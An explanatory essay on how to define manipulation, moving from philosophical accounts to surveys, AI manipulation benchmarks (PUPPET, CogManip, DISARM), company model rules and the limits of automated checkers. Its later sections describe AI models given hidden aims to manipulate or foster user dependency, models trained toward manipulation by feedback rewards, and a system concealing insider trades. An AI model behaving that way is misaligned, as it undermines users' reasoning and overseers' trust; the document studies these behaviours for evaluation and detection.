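Klenk looks for a single feature that trickery and pressure share, and finds it in something manipulators fail to care about. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, people avoid manipulating others only if they meet two conditions:

- If their method had not revealed reasons to the target, they would have chosen a different method.
- The method they choose does reveal reasons to the target.

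A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do, and to do it because they recognise those reasons. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this as well as arguments can. The influencer needn't care about the target's goals. Klenk gives the example of a marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine without caring about the aims of everyone who walks past.

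The account explains why Mark counts as manipulating Carola into eating his lunch, since he uses the threat because it works. It also allows that people can manipulate without realising it, for instance by sulking until they get their way. Klenk considers a school cafeteria manager manipulative for displaying healthy food where pupils will choose it. The manager wants the pupils to eat the food but doesn't care whether they see a reason to. Klenk uses this case against the trickery account, because the manager isn't trying to put anyone into a faulty mental state.

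On this account, the assistant in the exercise case clearly manipulates the user, because it would have used any argument that worked. Finn also manipulates Eva, at least when she is half asleep and simply believes the clock, because a wrong time doesn't reveal a reason to get up. Her request doesn't change this verdict, just as it doesn't under the definition for language agents. The pension case depends on whether the employer would have dropped the default if the default gave staff no guidance, and the verdict on the cafeteria suggests that many employers would fail this test.

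The lung picture meets Klenk's first condition if the agency chose it because it best helps people understand the risks, and would have rejected one that didn't. It doesn't meet the condition if the agency simply chose whichever picture makes the most people quit.

The second condition is harder to defend. Klenk adds it to handle an imagined influencer who can communicate with the ultra-logical Mr Spock only through written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so the first condition would make it impossible to manipulate him, which Klenk thinks is wrong. But a proof meets the second condition too, so it is unclear how adding that condition helps. The condition also gives an unwelcome result when a doctor works hard to explain a treatment but does it so badly that the patient agrees out of confusion. The explanation revealed no reasons, so the doctor has manipulated the patient,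 though nobody would call the doctor careless in the way Mark is.

Klenk holds that manipulation has no degrees. Only its wrongness varies with the context, so lovers may manipulate each other without doing anything wrong. A job applicant who wears a smart suit because suits impress interviewers would presumably also be manipulating innocently. This makes the definition simpler, but people who want to know which influences to object to still have to separate the innocent cases from the wrongful ones.

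### Suitable reasons and honest disclosure

Dowding and Oprea, who also focus on the influencer, define what it takes *not* to manipulate. They begin with communicative influence, which gives the target an evident reason. The reason may come in words, in a picture or through an appeal to emotion. Such influence avoids being manipulative only if it meets two conditions:

1. The influencer also regards the reasons offered as suitable ones for the conclusion, even if other reasons outweigh them. Dowding and Oprea call this "suitable reasons".
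2. The influencer intends to give relevant and truthful information, and not to hide anything pertinent about their own intentions. This is "testimonial honesty".

The reasons don't have to be good. A woman who urges a friend to get vaccinated because none of her own vaccinated friends has caught COVID-19 is offering weak evidence, but she isn't manipulating anyone if she finds it convincing. Nor is a recovering alcoholic who recommends a local brewery's beer over a large manufacturer's but drinks neither. But suppose James argues his cousin Jacques out of believing in God, hoping that Jacques will kill himself so that James inherits his money. James doesn't meet the first condition, because he thinks his arguments are good reasons for atheism but not for suicide.

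Dowding and Oprea apply the conditions to a letter the British tax office sent to late taxpayers. The letter told them truthfully that nine out of ten people pay on time, and it raised the payment rate by 4.5%. Dowding and Oprea think the letter was plausibly not manipulative. To confirm this, we would need to know whether the officials responsible believed the figure and thought other people's punctuality was a reason to pay.

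The lung picture passes if officials have no hidden purpose and think lung disease is a reason to quit smoking. An official who approves the picture only to cut hospital costs, without saying so, is hiding something relevant.

Situational influence changes the circumstances of a choice without giving an evident reason. Many defaults work this way, and so does placing food at eye level. Because the influencer tells the target nothing, Dowding and Oprea hold that such influence doesn't meet the honesty condition and is always manipulative to some degree. Their way of judging the degree has roughly these steps:

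1. Find out whether people can already see the reason for the arrangement, or whether someone has told them. If so, treat the influence as communicative and apply the two conditions.
2. If not, write down what the influencer would say if they were being honest about it.
3. Ask how embarrassed the influencer would be to make this statement.
4. Ask whether people who heard it would feel manipulated.

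A cafeteria could explain without embarrassment that it puts healthy food at eye level because people tend to choose what they see there and it wants them to eat well. So the arrangement is only mildly manipulative, and it isn't manipulative at all if the cafeteria puts up a sign explaining this. A supermarket that sells its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder would be more embarrassed to explain why products are placed there. Singapore writes to citizens and permanent residents over 21 about being enrolled as organ donors, and Dowding and Oprea suggest that such a letter can turn a default into an open recommendation.

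This gives a graded answer to the pension case. An employer that thinks 6% suits most of its staff could say so in the letter, and then it would not be manipulating them. If its letter gives only the rate, the manipulation is mild. The employer that chose 6% to limit its matching contributions would have to write something like "We expect you to mistake this for advice", which few employers would be willing to do.

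The weak argument for exercise might still count as a suitable reason, since a suitable reason doesn't have to be decisive. But the assistant doesn't mention that people with higher incomes may have more time for the gym. It knows this is relevant, so it doesn't meet the honesty condition.

Eva's request counts in Finn's favour because Dowding and Oprea allow people who act on someone else's behalf to work from that person's outlook. For example, a financial adviser who thinks fossil fuels are the most profitable investment may leave them out when advising a client who cares about the environment. Finn acts on Eva's behalf, and he hides only what she asked him to hide.

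The weakest part of the proposal is its use of embarrassment, which depends on the influencer's character as well as the influence. Werner's Egon, who thinks other people's feelings are ideal whenever they serve him, could publish his reasons without embarrassment. Asking the targets whether they resent the influence helps, but some people resent all advice and others resent none. Dowding and Oprea themselves describe embarrassment as a shortcut for something hard to measure precisely.

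### A concept without sharp boundaries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more radical response, which is to deny that manipulation can be defined. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word is connected with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative.

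Cohen's 2025 book develops this idea into a theory that treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that an influence counts as manipulation to the extent that it resembles the clearest examples. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites these examples, and Cohen lists six features that make the metaphor more fitting. The table applies these features to the test cases, assuming that the employer counts on inertia.

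| Feature | Pension | Lung picture | Bedroom clock | Exercise argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to work the target like a machine | Partly | Partly | Yes, at Eva's request | Yes |
| Getting into the target's head | Hardly | Somewhat | Somewhat | Yes |
| Exploiting a vulnerability | Inertia | Perhaps disgust | Sleepiness | Worry about money |
| Lack of transparency | Partly | No | Only about the number of minutes | Yes, about why it chose the argument |
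| Unwanted effects on the target | For some staff | Disgust | No | Probably not |
| Departure from what people expect | No | No | No | Yes, if people expect it to believe its own arguments |

The exercise case most closely resembles clear manipulation, and the lung picture probably resembles it least, with the clock and the pension in between. Cohen would probably accept the clock as manipulation, because the book's opening list of manipulations in an ordinary morning includes setting one's own alarm fast. But the theory requires no particular combination of features and has no clear boundary. If two people disagree about the pension, they can use the theory to see which features they are weighing differently, but there may be no fact about which of them is right.

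Cohen supports this view with counterexamples to the existing definitions. One of them is a plain lie, which all four definitions count as manipulation. A passer-by asks Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows, but he is in a bad mood and says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Cohen thinks Smith lies without manipulating, because he doesn't need to understand the passer-by's mind or steer it. A defender of the trickery account could answer that some manipulation is crude.

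In another example, a beggar follows a family and waits until they enter an expensive chocolate shop before asking the father for money. The father believes in giving to people in need, wants to set his children an example, and gives. Cohen considers this manipulation, although the father acts on his own values and nothing is wrong with his beliefs or feelings. We could reply that the beggar has manipulated the situation rather than the father. Cohen rejects this defense of the definition because there is no sharp line between the two kinds of manipulation, and because much of the current debate is about nudges that work on people's surroundings.

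Noggle and Cohen have continued the argument in the Journal of Practical Ethics, which scheduled their four articles for September 2026 and comments by four other authors for March 2027.

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation as such is neither wrong nor bad. It isn't wrong as such because no feature that makes acts wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. It isn't bad as such because people need it to cooperate and understand each other when rational persuasion doesn't work or makes things worse.

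Noggle's encyclopedia entry contains a reply to this kind of view. A morally neutral concept may suit scientists who study how people influence each other, but in ordinary conversation people usually call something manipulation partly to criticise it. So Noggle and Cohen disagree partly about what the word is for. For example, they could agree that Finn does nothing wrong by setting the clock but disagree about whether he manipulates Eva.

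### Working without a definition

Other writers think practical work can go ahead without a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill argued in 2022 that for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying what made someone suspect manipulation and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem.

We might ask whether an employer may profit from its staff's trust in a pension default, or whether an assistant arguing for exercise may leave out a weakness it knows about. Most people could answer both questions without deciding what manipulation is. The lung picture is harder, because people who disagree about whether it manipulates smokers may also disagree about whether the state should disgust smokers 16 times a day, as in the 2015 trial. The clock raises few further questions as long as Finn keeps to the range Eva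 agreed to.

Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Gibert also rejects the common explanation that manipulation is wrong because it impairs or bypasses people's practical reasoning. If Gibert is right, we might not be able to tell whether a default or a picture wrongs someone even if we know exactly how it affects their reasoning.

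Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation, but proposes a legal right against some forms of it. An approximate definition would be enough for that right, as long as it picked out the forms that governments should regulate. Sunstein applies the idea to artificial intelligence, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", which means deliberately making something harder to do than it needs to be.

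A rule against sludge could stop an employer from requiring a notarized statement to leave the pension scheme, and a regulator could enforce it without deciding whether the 6% default is manipulative. The exercise argument would be harder to regulate because it doesn't obstruct the user or contain a false statement. A regulator would first have to decide whether withholding a known weakness is serious enough to outlaw.

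## How people, AI evaluations and company rules draw the line

A regulator who needs only an approximate definition could start from what people already call manipulative. Developers who test AI systems have needed a more exact definition, because a person or a program has to label each reply.

### What survey respondents call manipulative

*Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication* (Dekker, 2024) is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, co-supervised by Klenk, on which features of a message lead people to call it manipulative. Dekker showed Dutch respondents a fictitious campaign that used social norms to change how people use energy, and collected 100 valid responses. The campaign came from either the government or an energy supplier, and it either gave reasons for its goal or gave none.

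People who thought the campaign bypassed reason, or that its makers did not care about giving them reasons, also tended to find it manipulative. Ratings of trickery and covertness did not predict this judgment. At face value, the result supports the bypassing-reason account and Klenk's idea of careless influence over the trickery and covert-influence accounts. But when respondents described manipulation in their own words, they often mentioned trickery and covertness. Perhaps this campaign contained too little of either for those ratings to matter. Dekker suggests testing less familiar subjects to see whether the result changes.

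The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that perceived indifference makes people see manipulation. Leaving out the reasons made the campaign's makers seem more indifferent and more covert, but did not make the campaign seem more manipulative. People who dislike a campaign may rate it badly on every question. Or the effect may have been too small to detect in a sample of 100. The participants were also a convenience sample of mostly well-educated people. Only two questions measured bypassing, so the finding about bypassing is also tentative.

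van den Akker and Sunstein (2025), in *Do people like financial nudges?*, surveyed 2,100 people drawn from a representative Australian population. The survey described 36 hypothetical financial interventions. Some worked through quick, automatic thinking, which psychologists call System 1, and others through slower deliberation, or System 2. Respondents rated the interventions on approval, benefit, ethics and manipulation, and on how likely they were to use them, both in general and if a bank proposed them.

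The average ratings were neutral to favourable, and people strongly preferred the System 2 interventions. This preference fits the bypassing-reason account, as does the finding in the 2018 study of undue influence that giving reasons made an influence seem less manipulative. Explaining how an intervention worked made no significant difference, although van den Akker and Sunstein had expected people to prefer transparency. This is only weak evidence against the covert-influence account, because everyone in the survey read a description of the intervention and so knew about the influence even without the explanation.

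Respondents also preferred interventions that the survey framed as saving more over those it framed as spending less, though the two goals are nearly the same. None of the four definitions explains this preference. The ratings probably reflect how attractive a goal sounds as well as how the influence works.

Whether a bank proposed the intervention made little difference. The research was a collaboration with a large Australian financial institution, which has an interest in that result. Dekker also found no effect of the source, but van den Akker and Sunstein review other studies that found one. In one, Americans' support for a nudge depended on whether they were told the Bush or the Obama administration had chosen it. In another, the designer's perceived intentions explained why people accepted a nudge from some designers but not others. Real cases can also provoke stronger reactions than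 hypothetical ones. The Dutch bank ING used customers' transactions to identify new parents, then nudged them to invest for their newborns. The public and the media were outraged.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

A survey can leave the word "manipulative" to its respondents, but an evaluation of AI systems can't. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed the available definitions and found that they vary along four axes:

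- Incentives: does changing people increase the reward that the system receives in training?
- Intent: can we understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective?
- Covertness: how far are people unaware of how the system is trying to change them?
- Harm: does the influence leave people worse off?

Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. A video recommender's choices affect the viewer's habits, which affect how much the viewer watches later. If the system's reward depends on later viewing, a path runs from its actions through the viewer's habits to its reward, so it has an incentive to change those habits. But it may never learn to act on that incentive. An untrained system could also behave manipulatively by chance, with no incentive. Carroll and colleagues add that the training objective doesn't reveal every source of manipulation,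 because a language model can copy manipulative behavior from novels and web pages. This is a problem for the definition by Kenton and colleagues, which relies on the objective to determine whether an AI system benefits.

Intent separates a deliberate pattern from an accident, such as when a system trying random actions while learning happens to mislead someone. One proposed test for intent is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. To apply this test, researchers need to know what the system predicts, but they can rarely inspect a language model's predictions about the world.

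Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and assent to it, and coercion if people know about it but don't assent. This leaves no obvious place for the coworker who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic, since he neither has her assent nor forces her. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that researchers can measure covertness by asking people. Users may misunderstand what a system does, and asking whether it changed them may itself prompt them to say yes.

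To assess harm, researchers have to compare how a person is with how they would otherwise have been. For a social media feed, the comparison might be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no feed at all. Each gives a different answer, and choosing among them involves a value judgment. Apparent manipulation also isn't always harmful. Carroll and colleagues mention opt-out organ donation, which greatly increases registrations, as a possible case of beneficial manipulation. But a definition that dropped harm and counted all intentional influence as manipulation would be too broad. Software that orders maths exercises to help students learn would count as manipulative, even if a student had asked for that.

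Carroll and colleagues explain the difficulties with each axis without choosing one definition. Researchers who build evaluations have had to choose.

### What four recent evaluations label

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. They treat nudging as something separate, so a pension default falls outside their definition however it works. In practice, a language model acting as judge looks for eight cues in each reply:

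- appeals to fear;
- appeals to guilt;
- attacks on an out-group;
- doubt about the user's sources of information;
- doubt about the user's own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies about public policy when the model had instructions to use such cues, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A cue counts even if the influence benefits the user, because Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful in itself.

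*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities and steers people away from rational thinking. This definition combines the covert-influence account with parts of the others. The paper's taxonomy, PUPPET, lists 17 tactics of manipulation, including fear, guilt, hope, vivid stories about one person, framing and defaults. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, exclude nudges.

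PUPPET classifies influence as manipulative or not before considering whether it is wrong. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people seek everyday advice from an AI system and labelled each conversation according to the system's instructions. Some instructions gave the system a harmful hidden aim, such as making a lonely user dependent on it, while others gave it a hidden aim meant to serve the user's wellbeing. Both conditions count as manipulative, even though the second is well intentioned.

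*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with or bypasses deliberation and serves the manipulator's goals, citing Carroll and colleagues. This definition requires intent and covertness but not harm. The benchmark tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and wrote down its reasoning before each reply. Another copy of GPT-4o read the reasoning and replies and scored 15 strategies from 0 to 10.

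This arrangement gives the judge something close to the influencer's own view, which the trickery account requires and an ordinary transcript leaves out. But the judge's instructions are so broad that even one extra sentence of empathy must receive a score if the model planned it for a purpose. A model that decides to comfort a grieving user, and then does so, could therefore score for manipulation even if its sympathy is appropriate.

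One of the benchmark's own tests suggests that it sometimes penalises caution. When Yue and colleagues told the model DeepSeek-V3.2 to prioritise objectivity, completeness and the user's autonomy, its scores for creating dependency and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points. But its scores rose for obfuscation and for "strategic sandbagging" (hiding a conclusion behind a neutral manner). Yue and colleagues think this may reflect careful wording rather than harmful manipulation. A model that leans towards one option without saying so, but sets out both sides so that the user can decide, might get the same score.

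DISARM is an interface that warns users about manipulation during a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective that is hidden from them. The study's AI agent used PUPPET's tactics, including the emotional ones, but had only harmful aims. Before each reply, the agent chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the interface took its labels from those choices.

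Among 488 participants, those who saw no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale toward the belief that the agent was promoting, while those who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points. Disclosure worked much better here than in the experiments on defaults, where it did little to weaken the nudge. This may be because the default experiments revealed aims that many participants could accept, such as protecting the climate, while DISARM revealed an agent working against the user.

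The warnings also make it unclear how Smith and colleagues' own definition applies. Once the interface has named the agent's objective, that objective is no longer hidden from the user. The agent's next reply might then be manipulation for a participant who sees no warnings but not for one who does. The interface labels it either way, because the agent's plan hasn't changed.

In their main tests, all four groups gave the model its goal in a prompt. Carroll and colleagues were more concerned with manipulation that arises from training without anyone intending it, as happened when Williams and Carroll rewarded models for positive feedback. A test that supplies the goal can show how a model pursues it, but not whether training would have given the model such a goal.

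### The lung picture under two sets of labels

Suppose a health agency's chatbot accurately describes a diseased lung in graphic detail to Carl, the smoker who knows the statistics but never thinks about them. The eight cues and PUPPET's tactics treat this message differently, and small changes to it matter more under one than the other.

| What the chatbot does | The eight cues | PUPPET |
|---|---|---|
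| Describes the lung and says that it wants Carl to quit | No fear cue, because it doesn't exaggerate or invent a danger | A fear tactic if the fear biases Carl's decision, but no hidden aim |
| Gives the same description but hides that the agency's aim is to cut hospital costs | Still no fear cue | The same possible fear tactic, now with a hidden aim |
| Adds, truthfully, that smoking at home harms Carl's daughter, to make him feel guilty | A guilt cue | Probably a guilt tactic |

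The eight cues cover accurate appeals to guilt but not accurate appeals to fear. Akbulut and colleagues define the fear cue as stirring up excessive emotion by exaggerating or inventing dangers. Their guilt cue requires only that the message make someone feel they have acted wrongly or harmfully. If Carl really is harming his daughter, some guilt would probably be appropriate under the norm-deviation account, much as Barnhill approves of making an embezzler feel guilty, but the judge would still label the message.

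PUPPET's definition of the fear tactic refers to fear that "biases decisions" and doesn't mention accuracy. A labeller could reasonably think that fear corrects Carl's decision instead. Even if the tactic applies, it is unclear whether the openly stated version is manipulation, because Shen and colleagues don't require every feature of their taxonomy to be present. They use the features to judge how far an influence undermines someone's control and by what means.

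### How far the labellers agree

The groups measured agreement in different ways. Krippendorff's alpha and kappa are both 1 when agreement is perfect and about 0 when it is no better than chance.

| Who or what the researchers compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge for the eight cues and experts, on clear cases | Accuracy | 0.948 |
| The same judge and human labellers, on difficult cases | Accuracy | 0.573 |
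| Experts and the same judge, on a few difficult cases | Alpha | 0.15 |
| Experts and laypeople, on a few difficult cases | Alpha | −0.046 |
| Two people naming the tactic in 98 PUPPET turns | Alpha | 0.47 |
| Two people rating manipulation in 17 PUPPET conversations | Alpha | 0.61 |
| The same two people rating pursuit of a hidden aim | Alpha | 0.80 |
| CogManip's judge and human annotators, on 1,680 dialogues | Correlation | 0.459 |
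| Two DISARM researchers labelling 100 replies | Kappa | 0.352 to 0.486 |
| An AI classifier and those two researchers | Kappa | 0.010 to 0.106 |

The judge for the eight cues did very well on clear examples and poorly on difficult ones. Akbulut and colleagues built the difficult set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and left out obvious negatives, so the judge's accuracy on that set understates its accuracy on ordinary conversations. But on these difficult examples, where a disputed definition matters most, the experts hardly agreed with the judge and agreed with laypeople no better than chance. Akbulut and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the cues, which are open to interpretation and lack precise linguistic markers.

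The judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores (a correlation of 0.459), though Yue and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the judge is reliable. They calculated the correlation after putting each annotator's scores on a common scale, because some annotators gave totals from 0 to 120 while the judge's totals mostly fell between 20 and 40. The correlation is therefore little evidence of how much manipulation a given score represents.

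PUPPET's annotators agreed most on whether the AI system was pursuing its hidden aim, and less on how manipulative it was. With only 17 conversations, the difference could be chance. A real difference would make sense, though, because an annotator who knows the aim can look for attempts to promote it without deciding what counts as manipulation.

Smith and colleagues took their labels from the agent's plan because their classifier performed badly. The plan is reliable evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but a company monitoring someone else's AI system wouldn't have it.

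Even if everyone agreed on the labels, we could not tell from them whether an influence worked. Shen and colleagues applied four earlier sets of detection prompts to their conversations and compared the results with how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.137). In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, people were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations with attacks on an out-group. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear or guilt when a user is already resisting.

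### What companies tell their models

Several AI developers now address manipulation in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis.

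Anthropic's rule on emotion is close to the norm-deviation account. Claude could describe the diseased lung to Carl under this rule, since the description is accurate and bears on his decision to smoke. The rule would forbid Jack's reminder to Jill about the layoffs, because her worry had no bearing on the holidays. OpenAI's rule against steering has no separate test for emotional appeals. An assistant that brought up the layoffs to get its own way would break OpenAI's rule. The rule applies less clearly if the assistant did so to help Jill reach a goal she had set herself.

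The documents also differ on what the model should be willing to reveal. Anthropic's constitution says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This resembles Dowding and Oprea's embarrassment test and has the same weakness, since it is only as reliable as the model's sense of what should make it uncomfortable. OpenAI's examples concern an assistant leaving out facts and viewpoints, and an outsider can look for those omissions without knowing how the assistant would feel about admitting them.

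In the exercise case, Anthropic's test is whether the assistant would be comfortable telling the user that it picked a weak argument to suit her worries about money. An assistant that cared about her judgment probably wouldn't be. The assistant also left out the argument's main weakness, a relevant fact, which matters under OpenAI's rule. But the user wants to exercise, so the assistant could reply that it was pursuing only her agenda.

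## Why no single checkable condition follows

A company can write a rule that leaves its model some room for judgment, but a checker has to return an answer. This table lists the verdicts on the four test cases and any conditions they depend on.

| | Trickery | Norm-deviation | Covert influence | Bypassing reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension | Depends on what the employer thinks of the view it gives staff | Depends on whether staff end up with a worse view than they would have had | Depends on whether an unread letter makes an influence easy to discover | Depends on how far each employee considers the matter |
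| Lung picture | Depends on whether the agency thinks the fear fits the danger | Depends on how frightened the smoker already was | No | Depends on whether fear can be part of deliberating |
| Bedroom clock | Depends on whether Finn counts on Eva being half asleep | Depends on whether Eva believes the clock | No | Depends on whether her thinking the evening before counts |
| Exercise argument | Yes | Depends on how far exercise really raises earnings | Depends on whether the way the assistant picks arguments is part of its influence | Depends on whether deliberating badly is enough |

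Only three of the sixteen cells contain a plain yes or no. Eight others lack a fact about the people or the world that an investigator could in principle find out, such as what the agency thinks of smokers' fear. In the remaining five, somebody first has to decide what the definition means. These are the pension and the exercise argument under covert influence, and every case except the pension under bypassing reason. For example, evidence about Eva's morning can't settle whether her thinking the night before counts as deliberation.

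### No definition implies another

The definitions might still be nested, so that every influence that meets one also meets a second. A developer could then check only for the second kind, because avoiding it would mean avoiding the first as well.

The four cases below rule this out. Each counts as manipulation under a different one of the four definitions and not under the other three, so together they cover all twelve ordered pairs of definitions. Beliefs are judged here by the evidence under the norm-deviation account. The covert-influence verdict depends on whether the target knows that what the influencer did is affecting the choice, and the bypassing-reason verdict depends on whether the target deliberates too little.

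- **Trickery only.** A debating society assigns Priya to argue for a new bypass. She tells the audience that she thinks the bypass is a mistake, but she wants to win, so she tries to give them a belief she considers false. In fact the bypass is a good idea and her arguments are sound, so the audience's beliefs improve. They know what she is doing and why, and they spend an hour weighing what she said.
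- **Norm-deviation only.** The house buyer's uncle, who has sincerely counted the survey twice, persuades her that the risk of subsidence is 60% instead of 20%. She knows that he is trying to persuade her and how, and she thinks it over all evening.
- **Covert influence only.** Tom reads whatever lies on top of the pile by his bed. His sister Marta puts an accurate leaflet about his blood-pressure tablets there, and he has no easy way to find out that she did. She thinks the leaflet will improve his judgment and it does. He considers it for a week before he decides to see his doctor.
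- **Bypassing reason only.** An employer's letter explains that 6% is the default, that most people keep defaults, and that it chose 6% for this reason. Ines reads and understands the letter, then stays in the scheme without considering how much to save. The employer thinks 6% suits her, and it does.

Few people would call Priya a manipulator, but the trickery account's condition has no exception for influencers who admit what they are doing.

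Whether the uncle counts as manipulative under the bypassing-reason account depends on how we read it. If manipulation means making someone's deliberation worse, he meets that definition too, because he leads the buyer to count one finding twice. For beliefs, that reading is nearly the same as a norm-deviation account that uses evidence as its standard. The two accounts differ again if the standard is truth, because the uncle could honestly pass on a survey that mixes up two houses, and the buyer could reason perfectly from it and still end up with a false belief.

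These cases also show that a combined condition would need every definition, because each one covers a case that the others miss.

### Any, all or a majority

Instead of choosing one definition, a developer could try to combine the four verdicts. The following table sorts 100 messages from an AI assistant by the definitions they meet. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of message | Number | Definitions met |
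|---|---|---|
| Plain answers and sound reasons, openly given | 55 | None |
| Honest mistakes that the user believes | 11 | Norm-deviation |
| Reminders that the user follows without thinking | 9 | Bypassing reason |
| Useful facts put first, without the user noticing | 7 | Covert influence |
| Sensible settings filled in, which the user neither notices nor considers | 6 | Covert influence, bypassing reason |
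| Open guilt trips | 5 | Trickery, norm-deviation |
| Made-up customer reviews that the user weighs carefully | 4 | Trickery, norm-deviation, covert influence |
| Made-up emergencies that the user acts on at once | 3 | All four |

Suppose the first 88 messages are ordinary help and the last 12 are clear manipulation. A rule that flags a message when it meets any definition flags 45, including all 12 manipulative messages. The other 33 are ordinary help, so nearly three in four flags are false alarms. A rule that flags a message only when it meets every definition flags only the three made-up emergencies and misses the guilt trips and fake reviews.

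Flagging messages that meet at least two definitions seems much better, but the result depends on how we count definitions. If trickery and norm-deviation count separately, the rule flags 18 messages, including all 12 manipulative ones. If they count as one, because they are two versions of the same account, a guilt trip meets only one definition and the rule misses all five guilt trips.

Under a third approach, the checker flags messages that meet all four definitions, clears those that meet none, and returns "undecided" for the rest. On the invented set, this settles 58 messages, but 55 of those are plain answers that hardly anyone would have worried about. The 42 undecided messages include nine of the 12 manipulative ones. A company could still use the rule to decide which messages people should review.

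The rule is less useful for the test cases. It can never flag the lung picture or the clock, because neither counts as manipulation under the covert-influence account. It also can never clear the exercise argument, because that argument counts as manipulation under the trickery account. The pension could get any of the three answers, depending on the employer and the employee.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, raises a further problem for definitions that join several conditions with "or". A designer may reduce one kind of manipulation and leave the others untouched, as when a disclaimer addresses hidden influence but not influence that bypasses reason. A developer who learns only that a message was "manipulative" therefore doesn't know what to change. Klenk also points out that such a definition can inherit the false alarms of each of its conditions, as the rule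 that flags 45 messages does. Treating the conditions as signs of manipulation, none of which is enough alone, could avoid this, but then somebody has to decide how many signs are enough.

### Cases that look the same to a checker

Even if everyone agreed on one definition, a checker might not be able to apply it. Let *v*(*x*) be everything the checker observes about a case *x*, and let *D*(*x*) be the definition's verdict on it. The checker can't apply the definition reliably if two cases *x* and *y* look identical to it but get different verdicts, so that *v*(*x*) = *v*(*y*) but *D*(*x*) ≠ *D*(*y*).

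1. The checker's answer is some function *f* of what it observes, so *f*(*v*(*x*)) = *f*(*v*(*y*)).
2. Since *D*(*x*) ≠ *D*(*y*), that one answer is wrong for either *x* or *y*.

More computing power, a more capable model as judge, or randomizing the answer doesn't help. A checker that labels each of the two cases "manipulative" with probability *p* is right with probability *p* in one and 1 − *p* in the other, so its average accuracy is one half.

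In the exercise case, the assistant might write that people who exercise earn more on average, and the user might thank it and leave. Under each definition, the transcript of that exchange would fit both a case of manipulation and an innocent one.

| Definition | What a checker would have to observe | Two cases with the same transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Trickery | The state the assistant is trying to produce, and whether it regards that state as faulty | One assistant rates the argument as weak; another rates it as strong |
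| Norm-deviation | The user's state afterwards, the state she would otherwise have been in, and the right standard | One user had no view and now overrates the link; another had expected exercise to double her pay, and the modest claim brings her estimate down |
| Covert influence | Whether the influence is intentional, and what the user knows or could easily find out | One user knows that the assistant picks arguments to suit her worries; another has no easy way to discover it |
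| Bypassing reason | How the user reaches her decision | One user thinks about it for a week; another joins a gym within a minute |

In a shorter example from Klenk, "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. Klenk doubts that anyone could reliably classify such a sentence without considering the speaker's motives or how the sentence came about.

The argument rules out a checker that is always right, but a checker could still be right most of the time. If 90 of 100 identical transcripts come from assistants that believe the argument, a checker that clears all of them is right 90 times. But it misses the ten assistants that don't believe it, which are the ones the developer was looking for.

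### Looking behind the transcript

A checker with more access can tell more cases apart. If it had each assistant's rating of the argument, it could distinguish the two assistants in the first row. It still couldn't distinguish the two users in the last row, who differ only in what they do after closing the chat.

An AI system's beliefs and aims are also difficult to read. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that announces whether it will trade on insider information and whether it will admit this to the user, with a coin toss settling each announcement. One time in four, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, but the system did not choose the combination for its effect on anyone. Another system could produce the same words because hiding the trade protects its profits.

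Asking the system afterwards what it thought may not help. Shkolnikov describes a game in which someone tells a language model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The experimenter removes all randomness until asking for the number, so the model is in the same state in every run. If the experimenter then allows randomness in the last answer, different runs can produce different numbers, even though the model can't have settled on a different number in each run before the question. An assistant's answer to "Did you think that argument was weak?" might likewise form only in response to the question.

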